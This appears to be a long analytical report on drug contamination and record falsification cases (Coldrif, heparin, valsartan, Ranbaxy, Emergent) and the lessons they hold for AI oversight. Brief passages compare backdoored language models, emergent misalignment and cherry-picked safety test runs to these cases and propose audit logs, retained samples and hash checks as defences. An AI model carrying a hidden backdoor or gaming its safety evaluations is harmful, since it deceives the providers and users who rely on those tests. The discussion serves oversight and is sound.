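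Indian rules require the state to inspect the factory every year, but two state health officials told Reuters that nobody had done so since 2023. A health association's report, covered in South First's *TNHDA flags regulatory gaps in drug monitoring after toxic cough syrup tragedy*, claims that there had been no annual inspections for at least 14 years. That claim is hard to reconcile with the state health minister's statement that Sresan had been penalized for minor violations in 2021 and 2023, unless officials found those violations some other way. *Coldrif fallout* (Sharma, 2025) reports that sources at India's federal drug regulator told a news agency that Sresan was not in any of the regulator's databases.

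Police arrested Sresan's owner, G. Ranganathan, on 9 October 2025, soon after the children died. Business Today's *Cough syrup deaths* (2025) reports that the state also cancelled the company's licence and suspended two senior drug inspectors.

The criminal case has been slower. In July 2026 the Madhya Pradesh High Court granted bail to a sales representative and to the owner of a firm. *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths* (Pahwa, 2026) reports that the firm supplied diethylene glycol. The court noted that the firm's material was food grade, not pharmaceutical grade, according to The News Minute's *Madhya Pradesh HC grants bail to 2 in connection with cough syrup*. It is unclear where the owner fits in the chain that Reuters traced. In November the Supreme Court refused bail to a doctor accused of continuing to prescribe the syrup, which Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of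 prescribing cough syrup* (2026) links to 26 deaths. *जहरीले कफ सिरप के आरोपी जी. रंगनाथन को झटका* (Kumar, 2026) reported on 5 December that the High Court had also refused bail to Ranganathan.

### FDA's response

FDA issued guidance on testing glycerin in 2007, after the Panama deaths. Fifteen years later the poison turned up mainly in propylene glycol, which that guidance did not cover. In May 2023 FDA extended the advice to propylene glycol, sorbitol solution and other high-risk ingredients. To address the gaps that the Panama shipment exposed, FDA also recommended that drug makers know who originally made each high-risk ingredient and who has repackaged or distributed it since. It recommended that repackers and distributors test what they sell, and that each certificate name the original manufacturer.

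FDA then began to check, and by late September 2023 it had reprimanded at least 28 companies for failing to prove that they had tested ingredients adequately, according to a Reuters count in The Jakarta Post's *Cough syrup deaths overseas prompts US crackdown on toxic testing* (2023). That was more than in the previous five years combined. Fourteen foreign manufacturers went on import alert lists, which let customs officials detain their products without examining them. Four of them had not answered requests for records. Another 13 of the companies were American, and several of these had relied on suppliers' certificates for ingredient purity. FDA had no indication that contaminated products had entered the US supply chain.

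Some firms did test, but badly. *Testing of High-Risk Drug Components for Diethylene Glycol and Ethylene Glycol* (Dionne, 2023) quotes a warning letter to a company that had tested some finished batches with a method meant for glycerin. The company had not shown that the method worked on finished products, and it gave FDA no worksheets or instrument readings to support its results.

FDA now expects importers of cough and cold medicines from India to supply test results. Under FDA's *Importing Liquid Cough and Cold Medicine from India*, a supplier's certificate is not enough, and the results must come from the drug maker's own samples of the delivered ingredients or from the finished medicine. A firm could forge a test report too, but an honest report would reveal both the Panama and the Coldrif contamination because the sample is taken after the last trader handled the drum.

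### Why manufacturers kept skipping the test

Cost explains why traders substitute the poison better than it explains why drug makers don't look for it. Scientists developed a cheaper and more accurate test after the Haiti deaths, yet nobody caught the poison before it reached patients in Panama. Indian companies have complained about the cost of extra testing for exports and asked the government to pay. The head of one small-business group's pharmaceutical wing predicted that a deadline to meet WHO manufacturing standards would close nearly half of the country's small factories, but this test is only part of the cost of bringing a whole factory up to those standards.

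Trust in certificates probably matters more, especially because skipping the test rarely has visible consequences. Suppose a factory receives 50 lots of solvent a year and one lot in a thousand is toxic. It could skip the test for 20 years, on average, before a bad lot arrived, and until then the certificates would seem reliable. Marion Biotech, whose syrups Uzbekistan's health ministry linked to 65 deaths, had exported cough syrup for more than a decade without testing its propylene glycol for these toxins. "No exporter in India used to test," its former head of operations told Reuters. He blamed the British standard the company followed for not explicitly requiring the test. The British regulator rejected this as unfair, citing wider guidelines that require tests able to uncover toxins, but said it was working to make the requirement more explicit.

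Weak enforcement seems the best explanation for why manufacturers kept relying on suppliers' certificates instead of testing. Indian law already required the test, and a company whose toxic product killed someone could face sentences of up to life in prison. But India had 37 local regulators, and after 12 children died in Jammu and Kashmir in 2019 and 2020, that government and neighbouring Himachal Pradesh each said that another state should investigate. A court found that the manufacturer, Digital Vision, had not proved that it tested its solvent, but still let it resume making medicines that did not contain propylene glycol. Indian authorities inspected 162 factories after the overseas deaths and found possible violations in 143. The American record also fits, since FDA cited few firms for skipping the test until it began asking for proof.

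India's own reform allows a rough comparison. From June 2023, every cough syrup for export had to pass a test in a government laboratory, but the government did not tighten testing for syrups sold in India, such as Coldrif. According to FDA (2025), Indian authorities said that neither Coldrif nor two other contaminated syrups found that autumn had been exported. This doesn't prove that the export rule works, because Sresan might not have exported Coldrif even without it. But a government test before sale would very probably have caught a batch that was almost half diethylene glycol, regardless of what was on the certificate.

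## Heparin and valsartan: contaminated batches that passed the required tests

The syrup makers could have found diethylene glycol with an existing test, but contaminated batches of heparin and valsartan passed the tests that the rules required. In 2007 and 2008, American patients received heparin, a blood thinner, that someone had diluted with a cheap substitute the official tests could not distinguish from the drug. In 2018, a customer of a Chinese drug maker found a probable carcinogen in valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine. The maker's own records showed signs of the carcinogen in batches from 2012.

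### Allergic reactions during dialysis

Heparin stops blood from clotting. Patients commonly receive it before heart surgery and during dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. On 4 January 2008, two children on dialysis at St. Louis Children's Hospital had life-threatening allergic reactions. Their eyes, lips and tongues swelled and their blood pressure fell, according to Washington University Outlook's *Drama in the Dialysis Unit*. Alexis Elward, an infectious disease specialist, suspected a chemical, because the reactions seemed to start as soon as blood reached the tubing. Hospital records showed two similar incidents the previous November.

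The hospital changed all the equipment, water sources and medicines, switched to another company's heparin and moved the clinic to a different part of the building. This protected the children, but because it changed everything at once, the hospital could not tell which product was at fault. It also alerted FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

CDC asked kidney specialists across the country about similar cases. On 9 January, a dialysis supply company told CDC that it had heard of about 50 in the previous two weeks. A second company had known of some since 10 December. By 30 January, investigators had identified 65 cases in 12 states (CDC, *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis*, 2008). In 94% of the cases, the patient had received heparin from one manufacturer, Baxter, while the most common make of dialysis filter was used in only 40%.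 Blossom and colleagues later compared 21 dialysis facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and also found an association with Baxter's heparin (*Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin*, 2008).

Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January. As reports kept arriving, it wanted to recall almost all its heparin, but it supplied about half the American market. *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how FDA had Baxter wait until the other large producer, APP, could supply enough to cover the shortfall. Meanwhile, FDA advised doctors who had only Baxter's product to give the lowest necessary dose as slowly as acceptable. Baxter expanded the recall on 29 February.

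APP was not an obviously safe alternative, because its main supplier was one of the Chinese manufacturers that other countries had linked to contaminated heparin. FDA investigated that supplier and concluded that the heparin APP sold in the United States was clean.

### Counting the victims

Nobody knows how many people the contaminated heparin killed. The Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008) refers to at least 81 deaths. Members of the same House committee later put the number at 149, according to *Congressmen Slam FDA's Handling of Investigation Into Tainted Chinese Heparin* (Brennan, 2016). FDA could not link any individual death to contamination. It examined 94 reports of deaths among heparin patients and judged that heparin had probably caused three, but it did not know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the reports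 gave a lot number, and many of the patients were so ill that their diseases could have killed them.

The missing lot numbers show a gap in how the drug rules trace lots. Manufacturers must record where they send each lot, but hospitals did not routinely record which lot a patient received.

Patient reactions were also an unreliable sign of contamination. When firms later tested samples they had kept, they found contaminated crude heparin from as early as May 2006, about 18 months before the first known cases in St. Louis. At least 10 countries found the contaminant in their supplies, but only the United States and Germany saw a rise in reactions. Experts attributed this partly to differences in the type of heparin and in how doctors gave it. In *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014) considered it likely that millions of American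 patients had received contaminated heparin. If so, most of them had no reported reaction.

### Why the potency test accepted the contaminant

Heparin is hard to test because it is a mixture of long sugar chains, which manufacturers extract from pig intestines. The chains vary from one animal to the next, and chemists have no method for reading a whole chain. The official American standard, set by the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), therefore relied mainly on heparin's effect on clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple test in which a sample passed if it slowed clotting as much as a reference sample did. Manufacturers also checked for stray proteins, fats and DNA, but HospiMedica's *Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate Bioassay Developed to Protect Heparin Supplies* (2008) reports that they had no test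 for other sugar chains.

The clotting test rested on the assumption that a contaminant would dilute the heparin and make it weaker. Suppose that a fraction *c* of a sample is filler, and that the filler has *r* times the potency of heparin. If the two effects simply add up, the potency of the sample relative to pure heparin is

(1 − *c*) + *cr*.

An inert filler has no potency, so a sample that is one-fifth filler has 80% of the proper potency. If the filler is 60% as potent as heparin, a sample with the same share of filler has 92%. A laboratory that rejected everything below 90% would reject the first sample and pass the second. These hypothetical numbers illustrate why the test detected chalk but missed a substance that itself slows clotting.

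The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), which chemists can make by adding sulfate groups to chondroitin sulfate, a cheap arthritis supplement. OSCS slows clotting much as heparin does. Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug centre, told reporters in March 2008 that it therefore "appears to be heparin when subjected to standard tests", according to BioPharm International.

An FDA official told the House investigators that OSCS cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin. FDA's investigators believed that Chinese producers of crude heparin added OSCS to cut costs. Chinese officials denied that the contamination happened in China and declined FDA's request for authority to run a criminal investigation there. Nobody has identified the culprit, but the contamination is unlikely to have been an accident, since OSCS probably does not occur in nature.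 *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* also reports laboratory evidence that someone deliberately added such contaminants in the first steps of production.

### How chemists found it

By late February 2008, FDA could distinguish contaminated heparin from clean heparin, although it did not identify the contaminant until 17 March. It could tell the two apart because two of the methods that FDA and its collaborators used show what a sample is made of, regardless of how it affects clotting.

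Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy records how the atomic nuclei in a sample behave in a strong magnetic field. Heparin produces a pattern with 16 characteristic peaks, and a foreign substance can change that pattern. Capillary electrophoresis uses an electric field to pull the sample through a narrow tube. Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) moves differently from heparin because it carries more sulfate groups. According to Devlin and colleagues, NMR could detect OSCS at 0.5% of a sample, and electrophoresis could detect it at 1%. Researchers also made OSCS themselves and matched it to the contaminant to confirm its identity.

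Investigators still had to show that OSCS could cause the reactions. In *Contaminated heparin associated with adverse clinical events and activation of the contact system*, Kishimoto, Viswanathan and colleagues (2008) compared suspect lots with control lots without knowing which were which. They linked OSCS to the activation of a group of blood proteins that can trigger inflammation and lower blood pressure. These effects matched the children's symptoms.

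### A Chinese plant without an FDA inspection

The active ingredient in Baxter's contaminated heparin came from Changzhou SPL, a Chinese plant partly owned by an American company, Scientific Protein Laboratories. Baxter had bought from that company's Wisconsin plant until 2004, when it applied to FDA to use the new Chinese one. FDA's policy was to inspect such a plant before approving it.

The House investigators found that an FDA chemist had picked the wrong plant from a drop-down menu, choosing "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". He also entered the correct identifying numbers for Baxter's application and the SPL plant, but the software did not flag the mismatch. FDA had inspected Changzhou Pharmaceutical in 2002, when it was making a diuretic and an antibiotic, and an official decided that it did not need another inspection. FDA then approved the SPL plant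 without ever inspecting it.

Baxter could have caught this mistake, since its own records showed it knew FDA had not inspected the plant. Chinese regulators listed the site as a chemical plant, not a licensed drug plant. Even so, Baxter relied on another company's earlier assessment and did not audit the plant itself until 2007, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012). By then it had been buying from the plant for about three years.

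Baxter's auditors visited the plant on 20 September 2007. In testimony recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Heparin Disaster*, an investigator said that they finished in a day and that he suspected they relied on the audited company to translate its records. Five months later, FDA inspectors found that the plant could not show that its process removed impurities. They also found unsuitable equipment and no adequate system for evaluating suppliers of crude heparin or the material they delivered. In April 2008, FDA sent a warning letter that effectively blocked the plant's exports to the United States.

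The House investigators wrote that the results of Baxter's audit differed significantly from FDA's, and concluded that either the auditors were not competent or the plant had deteriorated drastically in five months. But PharmTech's *FDA Inspection Program Under Scrutiny* reports that Baxter claimed to have found similar problems. Both accounts could be partly right if the auditors saw some of the faults but did not treat them as grounds to stop buying. Either way, the audit did not keep contaminated heparin off the market. Of the nine lots in its first recall, Baxter made eight between September and November 2007, around the time of the audit and just after it.

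A better audit might have shown that the plant had little control over what it bought, which would have been reason enough to look for another supplier. It probably would not have found the OSCS itself. The House investigators accepted that an inspection in 2004 could not have detected a contaminant that arrived later.

Auditing further up the supply chain was harder. Thousands of small workshops process pig intestines, and traders called consolidators combine lots from different workshops before selling them on. Two consolidators refused FDA full access during limited inspections, and one would not let inspectors walk through its laboratory or see its records. FDA still classified both inspections as "no action indicated". Baxter's investigators could not get into the upstream workshops in 2008 either. FDA responded by telling manufacturers they had to be able to trace crude heparin back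 to qualified suppliers.

### New rules for heparin

USP added NMR and capillary electrophoresis to its heparin standard on 18 June 2008. A second revision, in October 2009, introduced a more precise method. USP has since replaced electrophoresis with a form of chromatography that separates contaminants better, and replaced the clotting test with tests more specific to heparin. It also set limits on the length of heparin's sugar chains, one of which discourages manufacturers from blending failed lots into good ones.

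The new standard applied to the finished active ingredient, but the contamination had started earlier. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Heparin for Drug and Medical Device Use* (2013) recommends testing every lot of crude heparin for OSCS before use and rejecting any lot that contains even a trace. It also recommends that buyers know who made the material and audit their suppliers. FDA's *Heparin Importation* now asks importers to send the NMR and chromatography results with each shipment, not just a certificate. If a laboratory uses a method that does not follow the USP specifications, FDA suggests that it also test a sample with OSCS deliberately added, to show that the method can detect it.

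FDA's border tests found little further contamination. By the end of June 2010, the agency had collected 141 samples of imported heparin, and three contained OSCS. The last came from a shipment in December 2008, after FDA had declared the crisis over. Brennan reports that members of Congress complained that FDA took four years to place import alerts on more than 20 Chinese firms in the contaminated supply chain.

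Devlin and colleagues point out that most of the new tests target OSCS, so a different imitation might still get through. FDA has anticipated at least one, cattle heparin passed off as pig heparin, which could introduce a risk of mad cow disease. Its 2013 guidance therefore also calls for a test of the animal species.

### Valsartan: a new process and an unexplained peak

There is no sign that anyone contaminated valsartan on purpose. Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company, made the active ingredient and sold it to other drug makers. In November 2011, Huahai approved a process that used a different solvent. According to FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), a warning letter to the company, Huahai wanted to improve the process, increase yield and lower costs.

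During production, the solvent can break down and produce a compound needed to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. Huahai had not considered which toxic by-products might form this way or whether the new process called for new tests. Change control is meant to prompt both questions. Huahai formally approved the change, but the approval was of little use without that assessment.

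The problem came to light on 6 June 2018, when a customer complained about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents. The test plots each substance in a sample as a peak on a chart. The unknown peak turned out to be NDMA.

Chromatograms from the 2012 batches that Huahai used to validate the new process also showed at least one unidentified peak in the area where NDMA would be expected. Huahai told FDA inspectors that it had known of such a peak and treated it as noise. Two batches of an intermediate material had failed a test because of an unknown impurity. Huahai planned to identify the impurity but did not. It reprocessed the batches and released them for further production.

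FDA inspected Huahai in November 2016 and May 2017, before the customer complained. The inspections recorded quality defects, but neither led to a recall of valsartan, according to *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018). Huahai had also mishandled complaints before the valsartan case. In September 2016 a customer reported too much of a probable carcinogen in two batches of a different ingredient. Huahai took those batches back, reprocessed them and sold them outside the United States.

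After the 2018 complaint, Huahai investigated and attributed the NDMA to a combination of three factors in the new process, including the solvent. It concluded that only this process was affected. FDA then found NDMA in batches from another process that did not use the solvent. The agency faulted Huahai for failing to consider whether NDMA had spread through blended batches, reused solvent or shared equipment.

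### Could Huahai have known?

Huahai argued that predicting NDMA would have taken "an extra dimension over current industry practice", and that other firms had found NDMA in their valsartan too. FDA replied that "common industry practice may not always be consistent with CGMP requirements", and that Huahai's product had significantly higher levels than the others. But FDA's leaders had earlier suggested that the company could not have been expected to realize its product was contaminated, according to Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination*.

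FDA's case looks stronger on the company's failure to investigate unexplained peaks than on its failure to predict that the new solvent could lead to NDMA. Perhaps few companies would have made that prediction, but the company could have investigated the peaks without it, and had six years to do so.

Contaminated heparin made patients ill within minutes, and it still took an alert hospital to start the investigation. The NDMA in valsartan slowly raises the risk of cancer, so it gave doctors no sudden cluster of reactions to notice. If a patient develops cancer years after taking valsartan, a doctor cannot tell whether NDMA caused it. Laboratory testing was almost the only way to discover the contamination.

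FDA stopped imports from Huahai in September 2018 and sent the warning letter in November. In the letter, FDA enforced existing duties and referred the company to existing guidance on impurities that damage DNA. It asked Huahai to assess the risk of such impurities in every ingredient it made and to improve its procedure for evaluating process changes. It also wanted the company to compare each product's impurities with historical data at regular intervals to detect anything new.

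GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021) reports that the recalls spread beyond valsartan to two related drugs, losartan and irbesartan, from at least 10 manufacturers. FDA closed its warning letter to Huahai about three years after sending it.

### Imitations and hazards that no test covers

Contaminated batches of heparin and valsartan passed their required tests for different reasons. The heparin test reasonably checked whether a sample slowed clotting, but the contaminant OSCS also slows clotting. The valsartan tests had no limit for NDMA because nobody had asked whether the new manufacturing process could produce it.

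Testing more samples would have solved neither problem. The best defence against an imitation is a second test that works on a different principle. OSCS could pass as heparin in a clotting test, but it could not produce heparin's NMR pattern. The people adding it probably chose it because it would pass the clotting test, so publishing a test may lead people to find new imitations that pass it. To catch a hazard like NDMA, which nobody chooses to pass a test, the manufacturer has to work out what a changed process might produce and investigate results it cannot explain.

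AI companies face versions of both problems. A model with a backdoor resembles OSCS because it appears safe until someone uses a secret phrase. Emergent misalignment is closer to the valsartan case, since a customer who fine-tunes a model on flawed code may make it hostile without meaning to. A fine-tuned model that passes standard safety tests could therefore still have a hidden backdoor or a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

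Keeping samples would help with both. Firms could date the heparin contamination to 2006 because they still had old material to test with the new methods. A provider that keeps its customers' training files and finished models could likewise check them whenever researchers discover a new kind of failure. Storing the files is easy, though customers with confidential data may object.

The comparison is weaker for detecting anomalies. A chemist knows what pure heparin looks like under NMR, so any unexpected peak is suspicious. A fine-tuned model has no such reference, because the customer is paying for it to differ from the original. The provider could compare the fine-tuned model with the original on subjects unrelated to the customer's task, where the two should behave alike. Some difference is normal even there, because chance affects every training run, so the provider would first need to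 learn how much its models vary between runs.

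## Ranbaxy and Emergent BioSolutions: false records and audit findings not acted on

Huahai's old charts still showed the peak that the company had ignored, so FDA could work out years later what had gone wrong. By contrast, Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian maker of generic drugs, gave FDA false test dates and data, and an inspector who trusted its paperwork could have taken it for a well-run company. Emergent BioSolutions, an American contract manufacturer, made two companies' Covid-19 vaccines in one plant, and auditors reported poor contamination control there for ten months before one vaccine contaminated the other.

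### What Ranbaxy falsified

A drug maker sets expiry dates by testing stability. It keeps samples in a chamber at a controlled temperature and humidity. At fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, it takes some out and measures how much strength they have lost and which impurities have formed.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary admitted giving FDA false dates for stability tests on four antibiotics from its plant in Dewas, India. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, the company ran some tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, and ran others on the same day or a few days apart when they should have been months apart. It also kept samples in a refrigerator for unknown periods before testing them and did not disclose this.

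The refrigerator matters because drugs usually break down more slowly in the cold. To take an invented example, suppose a tablet loses half a percentage point of its labelled dose each month and must keep at least 90%. Its shelf life is 20 months. If the test samples sat in a refrigerator that halved the loss, the tests would suggest 40 months, and a patient who took an unrefrigerated tablet just before that date would get about 80% of the labelled dose. Nobody can calculate the real error, because Ranbaxy did not record how long its samples were refrigerated.

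The government's findings went beyond the guilty plea. When it took Ranbaxy to court in January 2012, it said the company's drug applications contained backdated tests and results for which no samples existed, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013) reports that an internal review found scientists had bought brand-name drugs and used them in place of Ranbaxy's own to win FDA approval. Ranbaxy never admitted this, and the State of Connecticut's *State Settlement Agreement*, one of the agreements that settled the civil case, records its denial of every allegation beyond the conduct in its plea.

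### An insider compares the records

Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy executive, ran the internal review in 2004. He assigned each member of his staff a region and had them compare the company's raw manufacturing data with what it had told regulators there, according to a book extract in ThePrint. Nobody had assembled this information for all regions before, because separate groups had developed products for different regions and almost never shared information.

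Late that year Thakur's boss, Rajinder Kumar, presented the results to a committee of directors in 24 slides. He told them that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had fabricated elements in their data. The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019) describes the presentation as partly a work in progress, with no data yet for the American market. The figure is therefore an internal estimate that no court has tested, but the directors had been told about the fabrication.

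Thakur said he alerted health authorities after the company failed to correct the problems. In April 2007 he sued Ranbaxy under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share in what it recovers. One of his lawyers told reporters that his information had led to the government's earlier actions against the company, according to Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013).

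The Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo bought control of Ranbaxy in 2008. An arbitration tribunal later found that the former owners, the brothers Malvinder and Shivinder Singh, had deliberately withheld the company's internal self-assessment report from Daiichi. LiveLaw's *Delhi HC Upholds Rs 3500 Cr Arbitral Award* reports that an Indian court upheld the tribunal's award of 35 billion rupees.

### How long it took, and what Ranbaxy paid

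Ranbaxy hired consultants to audit its Dewas and Paonta Sahib plants, and they told the company of GMP violations in 2003 and again in 2005. FDA inspections found incomplete testing records and an inadequate stability programme at both plants in 2006. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a warning letter to Paonta Sahib that June and an import alert against both plants in September 2008. FDA's first warning about either plant came about three years after the consultants' first report, and it blocked the company's drugs more than five years after that report. It is hard to know how many of these violations the inspectors would have found without Thakur.

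Besides falsifying test results, Ranbaxy sometimes failed to report them. In January 2003, for example, a batch of its acne medicine Sotret failed a dissolution test after accelerated ageing. Ranbaxy kept distributing that batch in the United States for another 13 months.

The subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for false statements to FDA. It agreed to a $130 million fine and a $20 million forfeiture. The company also paid $350 million to settle civil claims over drugs from the two plants, about $232 million to the federal government and $118 million to the states. Thakur received about $48.6 million of the federal share. Fortune's *Dirty medicine* (2013) notes that prosecutors charged no current or former Ranbaxy executive with a crime. The Associated Press reports that the federal government did not allege that the drugs had harmed anyone. However, poor stability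 data would make a weak drug hard to notice.

Under the 2012 court order, Ranbaxy also had to hire an outside expert to check its applications, withdraw any that contained false data, set up an office of data reliability and pay for outside audits. The order did not bring its other plants into compliance. FDA barred a third Indian plant, Mohali, from supplying the United States in September 2013 and a fourth, Toansa, on 23 January 2014, 12 days after inspectors left. Bloomberg News' *Deleting Drug Tests* (2014) contrasts this with the four months between inspection and ban at a plant owned by Sun Pharma, which later bought Ranbaxy. The court order probably helped FDA act faster at Toansa, because it had already given the agency a legal basis for stopping the plant.

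### What an inspector sees when the records are false

To detect a false stability file, an inspector has to compare it with something its author did not write. The file shows tests at three, six and nine months, all signed and within limits. Reading it more carefully doesn't help much, because whoever made up the dates presumably made them consistent.

Laboratory computers can supply that. An instrument records when each run started, and a properly configured system keeps an audit trail, a log of who created, changed or deleted each result and when. If the nine-month test has the same time stamp as the three-month test, the two weren't run six months apart, even if signed records say they were. Counting the samples left in the chamber can also show that a reported test used none. Thakur's staff applied the same principle when they compared raw data with the company's submissions, and they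 had the advantage of working there.

Inspectors also need the raw data to find tests that a laboratory ran but left out of its records. A quality control officer at the Sun plant told FDA that laboratory staff frequently tested samples before recording a final result, according to Bloomberg News. Suppose a borderline batch passes a slightly noisy test half the time. If the laboratory can test it up to three times and record only a pass, the chance of a recorded pass rises to 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, and the record is misleading even though every number in it is a real measurement.

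An AI company could do the same with a safety test, since one training run can come out safer than another by chance alone, as Cao and colleagues found. If a provider or vendor trained several versions, tested them all and reported only the best result, its fine-tuning process would look safer than it is. To detect this, an auditor would need a log of every run, written by the training system and stored where the staff who want the model approved cannot edit it.

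Unannounced visits make it harder for a firm to hide or remove evidence before inspectors arrive. They are less useful for detecting a stability file that someone falsified two years earlier. In 2014, FDA began a pilot in India in which inspectors came with little or no notice. The number of serious findings in such a programme is a poor measure of the effect of surprise, because inspectors might also have chosen more suspect plants or spent longer examining computers. To isolate that effect, FDA would have to choose at random which plants get notice and inspect all of them in the same way.

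### Two vaccines in one plant

In 2020 the US government paid Emergent to keep its Bayview plant in Baltimore ready to make Covid-19 vaccines. Emergent then contracted with Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. Each company's vaccine uses an altered virus to carry genetic instructions into the body, and Emergent grew the two viruses in separate areas of the same building.

On 5 March 2021 Johnson & Johnson's quality tests raised doubts about a batch that Emergent had made between 19 January and 21 February. Further tests found that it was contaminated with the virus used in AstraZeneca's vaccine. The batch was enough for up to 15 million doses. In its reply to FDA's inspection report, Emergent (2021) wrote that the batch had never left its control for further processing and that tests on its other batches found no such contamination.

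Emergent concluded that the most probable cause was contact with waste leaving AstraZeneca's area. FDA inspectors then reviewed security footage and door records from the weeks in question. Their April 2021 report, which the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published among its exhibits, describes staff carrying unsealed bags of waste from that area through the warehouse. The bags touched containers of materials waiting to go into production. Workers also squashed the bags by hand beside raw materials for the other vaccine.

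Staff also moved between the areas. The plant's procedures required them to change their protective clothing, shower and record it when they did. On 19 days, one worker entered both areas, but the shower log had a single entry. On 4 February an operator went into one vaccine's area, weighed ingredients for the other, and loaded materials into its growth tank, with no record of a shower or a change of clothing. Emergent had identified a batch of growth medium prepared that day as the likely route of contamination, but its investigation never considered this operator.

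The inspectors could count the missing entries in the shower log only because separate door and camera records showed how often people crossed between the areas. Time stamps expose a backdated test in the same way. FDA also found that Emergent brought in one of the vaccines without first assessing whether the building could decontaminate all the waste, which is a failure of change control.

Like a shared drug plant, a fine-tuning provider runs many customers' jobs on the same machines. Faulty software could train one customer's model on another's data, or send one customer's requests to a model trained for another. Such a fault might affect thousands of jobs at once. The provider has a simple check that Emergent lacked. It can record hashes of each job's dataset and finished weights, then automatically check the files against those hashes whenever it trains or loads a model. The check would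 not catch the error if the software had recorded the wrong file.

### Ten months of warnings

Emergent's customers and the government knew early that the plant was in poor shape. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) and an earlier staff memo, *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), record at least ten warnings before the contamination came to light. House Democratic majority staff wrote both documents, but both quote at length from audits and internal emails. In the table, BARDA is the federal agency that funds medicines for emergencies, and Operation Warp Speed was the government's vaccine programme.

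| Date | Who looked | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | BARDA | Failing quality systems, inadequate oversight by the quality unit |
| April 2020 | FDA | Untrained staff, poor separation of work areas |
| June 2020 | AstraZeneca | Deficient contamination control and quality management |
| June 2020 | Johnson & Johnson | Deficient disinfection, no formal strategy for controlling contamination |
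| June 2020 | Adviser to Operation Warp Speed | Inadequate staffing, "significant" compliance risk |
| June–July 2020 | BARDA | Critical faults in the quality unit, control of microbes and electronic records |
| September 2020 | FDA | Practices not compliant with GMP |
| October 2020 | Johnson & Johnson | Mould, damaged floors, overcrowded equipment |
| November 2020 | Emergent's own consultant | Work not compliant with GMP |
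| February 2021 | FDA | Still not compliant, many cross-contamination events |

The audits were good, and several identified the weaknesses that later let the virus used in one vaccine contaminate the other. But they came too late to influence the main decisions, or the companies went ahead anyway. The government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract in May 2020, after the first two warnings. Johnson & Johnson signed its manufacturing agreement on 1 July and sent Emergent its written audit findings on 24 July. That day, AstraZeneca signed a detailed agreement, and one of its staff wrote to Emergent that FDA did not think the plant was ready. Production of AstraZeneca's vaccine began within about a week.

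Both customers had accepted Emergent's plans to fix the faults. In June, Emergent's head of manufacturing, Sean Kirk, privately agreed with a colleague that the quality group had room to improve, and called that "a huge understatement". But a month later he assured AstraZeneca that the plant had the right fundamental quality systems. Such an assurance is about as reliable as a certificate of analysis that nobody has checked by testing.

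Emergent also tried to control what visitors saw. In early February 2021 it repeatedly refused to let Johnson & Johnson's quality staff in before an FDA visit. On 11 February, about an hour before FDA's tour, employees took yellow "hold" tags off two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine material that had a possible quality problem, then put the tags back that evening. A consultant to Emergent wrote that the purpose was "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* includes a company spokesman's response that Emergent had been "forthcoming with the FDA". FDA still found serious problems on that visit, so the missing tags do not explain why production continued.

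### Who could have stopped production

At least four parties could have stopped or delayed the work. Emergent's quality unit had the power to reject batches, and used it, but the site's senior director of quality changed twice between August 2020 and April 2021. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson could have refused to start. Johnson & Johnson's executives agreed to go ahead on 19 November 2020, although their compliance director had warned them about Emergent's limited experience.

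FDA made recommendations to Emergent after its September visit and showed it some leniency in February. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, later told House staff that the agency had relied too much on Emergent's experience, and said "Shame on us". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which paid for the plant, could have withheld its money but did so only after the contamination.

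The contracts gave Emergent little financial reason to stop on its own. The government paid it more than $27 million a month to reserve capacity, whether or not the plant made anything. AstraZeneca reported paying more than $21 million for 18 batches that never became usable vaccine. In February 2021, shortly before the contamination became known, Emergent's board gave Kirk a special $100,000 bonus on top of his regular one.

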